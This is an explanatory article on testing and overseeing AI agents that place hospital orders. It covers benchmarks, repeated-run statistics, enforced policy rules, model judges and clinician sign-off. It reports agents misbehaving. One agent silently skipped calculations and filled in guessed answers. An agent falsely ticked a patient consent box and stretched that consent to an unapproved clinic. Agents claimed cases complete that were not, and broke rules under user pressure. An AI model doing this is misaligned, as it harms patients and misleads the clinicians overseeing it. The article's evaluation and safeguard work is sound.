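All-or-nothing grading also catches work that an agent has skipped without saying so. One task combines 51 questions about hospital records. Claude Opus 5 answered 48 correctly when the researchers spread the questions over five tasks, but only 27 when they were all in one. In the combined task, it skipped 24 calculations and filled in the most frequent answers from the training examples instead. Claude Opus 5.5 answered all 51 correctly in both versions.

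Another category tests whether agents can find bad data. The researchers planted errors such as impossible measurements and conflicting demographics in eight tables totaling more than 800,000 rows. Opus 5.5 passed four of the category's eight tasks, the best result of the six agents. An agent that misses such errors in testing may also base an order on them.

The first release of *HealthAgentBench*, in June 2026, had 54 tasks in seven categories, and the best agent, GPT-5.5, completed about 42% of them. The current version has 75 tasks in nine categories, so its top score of 57.3% isn't directly comparable. That score comes from 43 successes with one attempt per task, which gives a standard 95% confidence interval of 46% to 68%. The scores of the next two agents fall within that range. None of the nine categories involves placing orders, so a hospital can't use the result to judge whether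 an agent writes to records safely.

### The right outcome by a forbidden route

Even a full comparison of the record before and after a run can miss a broken rule. If an agent shares a patient's file without permission and then books the right appointment, the appointment looks the same as one booked properly.

*BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) checks each action as the agent takes it. Its 47 simulated cases are based on the work of patient advocates, who help people obtain care that a clinician has recommended. The agent has to deal with insurers, clinics and suppliers. A run passes if the agent reaches every required outcome, has permission for each protected action, uses only facts it has confirmed, and does nothing the case prohibits.

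Fourteen models attempted each case three times, for a total of 1,974 runs. Agents reached all the required outcomes in 921 runs, but they also followed the rules in only 667 of those. Of the other 254 runs, 164 lacked a necessary permission, 126 included an action or message without evidence, and 88 included a prohibited action. Some runs had more than one of these faults.

In one case, a patient wanted a mobility scooter. Claude Opus 5 asked for permission to contact the primary care office, and the patient agreed. It then ticked a box on the consent form stating that the patient had reviewed how to withdraw consent, which it had never discussed with him. Later it cited the same consent when it booked an evaluation at a wheelchair clinic, although the patient had agreed only to contact with the primary care office. The false statement appeared on the form in all 16 runs that reached the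 outcomes in this case.

Grading outcomes alone would also change which model looks best.

| Model | Reached the outcomes | Also followed the rules | Followed the rules in all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.6% | 52.5% | 27.7% |
| Grok 4.6 | 66.0% | 52.5% | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 53.9% | 46.1% | 36.2% |

The test's rules may be stricter than ordinary practice. In seven of the hardest cases, agents reached the required outcomes in 52 runs but never passed. Within each case, the runs nearly always failed for lack of the same permission. No human advocate has taken the test, so it isn't clear whether experienced people would have asked for that permission. A hospital that writes its own procedural checks could try them on a few staff members first.

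The agents' own reports were a poor substitute for checking. Of the 717 runs whose final summary clearly claimed that the case was complete, 233 had not reached all the outcomes. When Vasudevan and colleagues gave two of the models a safe sequence of steps, one model's pass rate rose from 29.8% to 91.5% and the other's from 44.0% to 97.2%. Much of the difficulty was therefore in working out the procedure, which a hospital can often write down.

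### How often to repeat a task

Researchers use three measures for repeated runs. Pass@1 is the share of tasks an agent completes in a single attempt, pass@k is the share it completes at least once in $k$ attempts, and pass^k is the share it completes every time. For one task with a chance $p$ of success and independent runs,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass\textasciicircum}k = p^k.$$

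Pass@k is useful when someone can inspect several attempts and keep the best, as with code. In a live record, a failed attempt may already have placed a wrong order, so pass^k is the more relevant measure.

GPT-5.5 completes 46.3% of PhysicianBench tasks on a single attempt (pass@1). If it had that chance on every task, it would succeed on all three of three attempts for about 10% of tasks ($0.463^3$) and on at least one for 84.5%. Liu and colleagues report 28% for all three attempts and 57.4% for at least one (pass@3).

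This is because some tasks are much harder for this model than others. The reported figures are enough to estimate roughly how many of the 100 tasks it completed at each success rate.

| Times completed in three runs | Tasks expected with equal chances | Tasks, worked out from the reported figures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 38 |
| 1 | 40 | 13 |
| 2 | 35 | 21 |
| 3 | 10 | 28 |

(The last column assumes that the pass@3 figure comes from estimating each task's chance from its three runs and applying the formula above. A direct count of 100 tasks couldn't give 57.4%; by this reconstruction it would give 62%.)

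The 46.3% success rate doesn't predict how the model will do on a particular task, because the model fails some tasks every time, completes others every time, and is unpredictable on about a third. A hospital should therefore look at results for each kind of task, and could start by using the agent only where it passes consistently.

Passing a task three times in a row is weak evidence that an agent is consistent. An agent that fails a task 30% of the time will still pass all three runs 34% of the time. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, a tester needs 299 runs without a failure, since $0.99^{299} \approx 0.05$. These runs should use many patients, because repeating one case reveals little about the others.

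Testers should keep the orders from each run as well as the verdict, because an agent can fail every run while placing different orders, as happened in Bellibatlu and colleagues' reruns.

### Adding faults to the test

A live system can be slow to reply, and a physician may change the chart while the agent is working. An isolated copy doesn't have these problems, so the tester has to add them deliberately, as MedToolFault does for clinical tasks.

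Each fault needs its own expected outcome. If the server saves the potassium order but loses the reply, the record should end up with one order. If every write fails, the record should have no order, and the agent should report that the patient still needs potassium. In a third case, a script can place a physician's order just after the agent has searched for existing orders.

It is best to attach a fault to a particular write, such as the potassium order, rather than to whatever request comes next. Otherwise an extra search may trigger the fault first, as some of MedGuard's did. The log should show whether the fault occurred. If the agent never sent the order, the run is still a failure, but it provides no evidence about how the agent handles a lost reply.

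### Testing through the screen

Some hospitals may want an agent that works through the same screens as their staff, for example because the software has no suitable interface for programs. In *MedUIGym*, Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how much difference this makes. They built a simulated EHR in which an agent sees screenshots and uses a mouse and keyboard, and added a second interface that gives access to the same data through database queries or FHIR requests. They graded agents by the same criteria on both interfaces.

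One model, GLM-5.3-Flash, did 601 tasks both through a programming interface and through the screen. It completed 173 only with the programming interface and 81 only through the screen. On tasks from the nine benchmarks that the researchers kept out of training, its average score was 69.3 with the programming interface and 43.5 through the screen. But on a sample of MedAgentBench tasks, its success rate was higher through the screen, at 80.0% compared with 53.3%. The researchers don't explain this, but it may be because an order form supplies the structure that an agent otherwise has to write itself.

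The screen also creates new errors. In one task, the agent was looking for a patient's full history of contraceptive use. It searched for one drug while a 2018 to 2020 date filter from an earlier search was still active. It later cleared the filter but never repeated the search. In another task, the chart gave a respiratory rate of 30 breaths per minute, but the agent reported 18, the upper limit of the normal range printed on the screen.

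A second model reviewed the 601 screen runs and found errors of this kind in 156. In 98 the agent had clicked or typed in the wrong control or record, and in 46 it had set up a search or form incorrectly. The agent still earned full credit in 53 of the 156. Sometimes it had noticed and corrected the mistake, as when it clicked the notes field instead of the Save button and then saw that the form was still open. But in the contraceptive search, the agent missed part of the record and received the same score as it did with the complete results, so only someone who compared the two searches would have found the error.

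The screen agent looked much less dependable when tasks were repeated. Qiao and colleagues ran GLM-5.3-Flash 16 times on each task in the benchmarks kept out of training. It completed 45.4% of tasks in a single attempt and 78.8% at least once, but only 11.3% all 16 times.

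## Having software, another model or a clinician review each order

An agent that passes its tests will still sometimes write a wrong order, so a hospital may want each order reviewed before it takes effect. Fixed rules in software, a second model or a clinician can do the review, and each tends to miss different errors.

In an invented example, a patient's latest potassium is 3.2 mmol/L, but the agent misreports it as 2.9 and orders 60 mEq of potassium instead of 30. The patient, drug code, unit and format are correct, and 60 mEq would be the right dose for a level of 2.9.

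### Turning written instructions into rules

*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* describes a way to produce such rules automatically. Gemini 3 Pro reads the agent's prompt, the tool descriptions and a written policy, then drafts rules in Cedar, an open-source language for access rules. Ordinary software checks the draft for syntax errors and contradictions, and another model compares it with the original text. While the agent works, a separate program evaluates the rules before each tool call and permits any call that no rule forbids. This program contains no language model, so the agent can't get a forbidden call approved by arguing for it.

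Here is how four of the rules would treat the order for 60 mEq.

| Rule | What the program checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | The agent has restated the patient's record number and birth date, and the user's latest reply confirms the order | Passes once the user confirms |
| Patient link | The order names a patient, and it is the one the agent first looked up in this session | Passes |
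| Duplicates | No earlier successful order in this session has the same drug text | Passes |
| Allergies | The user has mentioned checking the patient's allergies | Passes once the user mentions it |

None of these rules compares the dose with the potassium level, so the wrong order goes through as soon as the user confirms it.

The duplicate rule covers only the agent's own orders in the current session, so it would miss potassium that a physician ordered an hour earlier. It also ignores dose and timing, and it has no exception for a second order that the clinician wants.

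Some of the other rules would cause trouble on a ward. One forbids every tool call after an error, including the search that could show whether a failed order went through after all. Another blocks any test order whose stated priority is not "stat" (immediate), and a third blocks "stat" unless the user asked for urgency. An agent could therefore order a routine potassium test only by leaving the priority field empty. The "stat" requirement came from an existing server's code, not the written policy. Someone who knows the hospital's work should read the rules before they take effect.

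### Rules that resist translation

The written policy comes from Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*. MedAgentBench has no safety policy, so they had language models write one with 88 rules, partly through an automated hazard analysis. They judged that 57 concerned things the agent could control, and that software could enforce 34 of those 57 rules.

The remaining rules mostly set a tone, forbid unsupported statements, prescribe the order of steps in a conversation, or depend on common sense. For example, a rule may require an "explicit" request without defining "explicit". A developer can sometimes substitute a cruder rule, as with the allergy rule. The program looks for words such as "checked" or "reviewed" in the user's messages, so it can confirm only that the user mentioned a check.

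The policy code also omits a rule against claiming that a task is complete without verifying it, because its developers thought enforcing this rule would require a model to interpret the agent's text. Simple orders may not need a model. In Ghafouri's study, a rule-based checker compared the orders agents reported with the orders they had sent and caught all 60 false claims of completion.

### What the rules do to violations and completed tasks

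Hong and colleagues wrote code for 23 of the 34 enforceable rules and tested it with GPT-5 on MedAgentBench's 300 tasks.

| Version of the agent | Runs that broke a rule | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Writes its own web requests | 39% | 64% |
| Typed tools | 23% | 59% |
| Typed tools and enforced rules | 0% | 67% |

The 0% follows from the design, because the software rejects any call that breaks one of the 23 rules. The more informative result is that agents with the rules completed more tasks than agents with typed tools alone, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.01). Their smaller lead over agents that wrote their own requests could be due to chance. Hong and colleagues suggest that the rules help because a blocked agent gets an error message explaining which rule it broke, so it can correct the order and try again.

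Telling GPT-5 the rules wasn't enough to make it follow them. All three versions had the full policy in their prompt, but on 50 tasks in which a simulated user tried to make the agent break a rule, it broke the rule in 62% of runs with typed tools.

These violations aren't the same as harm to patients, since a run also counted as unsafe if the agent couldn't supply information that a rule needed. The researchers left out ten enforceable rules because writing them takes medical knowledge, such as which units suit which drug. A hospital's pharmacists could write these rules. They could also add one that would stop the order for 60 mEq by recalculating the potassium dose from the latest result in the record.

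The policy code covers more of the 88 rules, but its developers tested it only on recorded runs. It blocked all 89 runs in which an agent that wrote its own requests attempted a write, and 79 of the 84 in which an agent with typed tools did. A single rule forbidding every write would have blocked at least as many, though the developers present the result as evidence of broader coverage. Agents in a recording also can't respond to a block by asking for confirmation. The test therefore doesn't show how many tasks an agent could complete under these rules.

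### Asking another model

Ghafouri used the planted errors described earlier to test model reviewers, or judges. Six open-weight models reviewed 193 correct MedAgentBench runs and 416 copies with one error each. The models were two sizes of Qwen3, two sizes of gpt-oss, Gemma 3 27B, and MedGemma 27B, a version of Gemma trained on medical data.

A judge that flags every run catches every error but is useless. Ghafouri therefore measures how much more often a judge flags the faulty copy than the correct original:

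$$\Delta = \Pr(\text{flag} \mid \text{faulty copy}) - \Pr(\text{flag} \mid \text{correct original}).$$

A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge that can't tell the two apart scores 0. The table shows the average scores of the six judges when they were instructed to examine each step. Each row adds information to the one above.

| What the judge sees | $\Delta$, error leaves the final answer unchanged | $\Delta$, error changes the final answer | Correct runs flagged |
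|---|---|---|---|
| The task and final answer | -0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| The agent's tool calls | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| The record system's replies | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| The agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

Judges need the record system's replies most when the agent misreports a value. In the example, a judge given only the tool calls sees a search for potassium and an order for 60 mEq, but not the server's reply of 3.2. Adding the replies raised $\Delta$ for misreported values by 0.64. Adding the agent's reasoning then lowered it by 0.18, perhaps because some judges accepted the agent's account instead of checking it.

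Misreported values remained the hardest errors for the judges even with all this information. The next table compares the judges with the rule-based checker.

| Planted error | Checker | Average judge | Majority of the six judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Dose off by a factor of ten | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Swapped unit | 30% | 99% | 100% |
| Ignored result | 100% | 78% | 85% |
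| Skipped check | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| Misreported value | 70% | 49% | 35% |
| False completion | 100% | 80% | 90% |
| Wrong code | 0% | 95% | 100% |
| All errors | 71% | 84% | 87% |

For the order of 60 mEq, a judge's chances are probably somewhat better than 49%, because the dose is also wrong for a level of 3.2, which gives the judge a second clue. But a judge may notice the clue and still pass the run. Ghafouri read the explanations for 40 verdicts of "safe", and in nine the judge had noted that the reported value contradicted the record. It would be safer to have the judge list every value the agent relied on and have software compare the list with the record.

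The checker and the judges work well together because the judges rarely miss wrong codes and swapped units, which the checker mostly can't detect. Either the checker or a majority of judges flagged 97% of the errors. The study can't show how many correct orders this combination would stop, because Ghafouri counted a run as correct only if it had passed the checker, so the checker could not raise false alarms.

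Adding more judges helped less, because they tended to miss the same errors. The best single judges had a $\Delta$ of 0.81, and all six together reached about 0.85. Medical training didn't help. MedGemma, a medical model, missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, while the other judges missed none. Nine cases is a small sample, but a hospital shouldn't assume that a medical model is the safer reviewer.

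When errors are rare, a larger share of warnings are false. Ghafouri calculated that if 1% of runs contained an error, only 25% of the strongest judge's warnings would be real, compared with 63% if 5% of runs did. Clinicians who get three false warnings for every real one may start to ignore them all.

These judges are small or fairly old, and a current frontier model would probably do better. They also reviewed each run only after it had finished. A judge that reviews an order before it goes out can catch a wrong dose, but a false claim of completion appears only in the agent's closing report, so a hospital would also need to review that report.

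### Leaving the signature to a clinician

A hospital can also let the agent prepare orders but not activate them. In FHIR, the agent gives the order the status `draft`, which means it isn't ready to act on. The order waits in a clinician's list, and the pharmacy starts work only after the clinician signs it and the status changes to `active`. This protects patients only if the agent's account isn't permitted to sign orders. The policy code would also need to change, because one of its rules blocks any drug order that isn't `active`.

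How well a clinician can review a draft order depends heavily on what the screen shows beside it. If the screen shows only the agent's summary, "Potassium 2.9, replace with 60 mEq", the clinician has little reason to object, because the dose fits the hospital's rule. If the record system itself adds the latest result, the clinician sees a potassium of 3.2 beside an order meant for 2.9.

Nobody seems to have measured how often clinicians miss errors in orders that an agent has drafted. The closest evidence is a randomized trial of drafted text at a children's emergency department. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026), posted on medRxiv, reports that clinicians reviewed 58 discharge documents drafted by a language model and edited 48 of them. They removed 18 of the 22 unsupported statements the model had added, but corrected only 6 of the 22 abbreviations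 it had expanded wrongly.

The numbers are small, and the trial found no seriously consequential discrepancy in any of the 117 final physician records, with or without AI drafts. Still, the difference is large. Someone who knows the patient tends to notice a claim with no basis in the chart, but may miss a wrongly expanded abbreviation because it can look normal. The order for 60 mEq is more like the abbreviation error.

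Editing can also remove correct material. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (2025), six emergency physicians in South Korea wrote notes for 50 test cases with and without a model's drafts. On a five-point scale for completeness, the notes written with drafts scored 4.23 and those written without them scored 4.03, according to JUCM, but the unedited drafts scored 4.34. The loss is slight, and a shorter note may be better, but leaving the repeat test out of a pair of orders would matter more.

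A hospital could measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting some in draft orders on a test copy of its system, as Ghafouri did with the models. Only counting how often clinicians change a draft would leave out the errors they overlook.

Clinicians' time is limited, so it makes sense to run the software rules first and send clinicians only the orders that pass. For potassium and other drugs that can cause serious harm, I would still require a clinician's signature, even if the order passes both the rules and the model's review.

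### Errors in live use

Little is known about how often agents make these errors with real patients. A short review of clinical agents (Ardic, 2026) found mostly technical tests and proofs of concept, and few prospective studies in routine care.

Incident reports may fill part of the gap. In August 2026, ECRI, a patient safety nonprofit, extended its Problem Reporting Network to errors, malfunctions and near misses involving AI. ECRI investigates reports from hospitals and clinicians and shares its findings with whoever submitted them. A near miss could be an order for 60 mEq that a pharmacist stopped.

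ECRI also surveyed 124 hospital leaders responsible for quality, safety, risk and compliance. Pennic (2026) reports that 31% had encountered an incorrect or misleading AI output in the past year. When asked whether an AI error had reached a patient or affected a care decision, 9% said yes and 35% weren't sure. These percentages are shares of respondents, not of AI outputs, and the survey wasn't limited to agents that place orders.

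Voluntary reports don't provide an error rate either, because they don't show how many orders agents placed or how many were wrong. Staff miss some errors and don't report all the ones they notice. According to TechTarget, ECRI attributes underreporting partly to complicated reporting systems and to workplaces where staff don't feel safe speaking up. A rise in reports could mean more errors, more use of AI or better reporting.

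To estimate how often its agent drafts wrong orders, a hospital would have to log every order the agent drafts and have pharmacists check a random sample against the record. If they found 5 wrong orders among 500, the estimate would be 1%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.3% to 2.3%.
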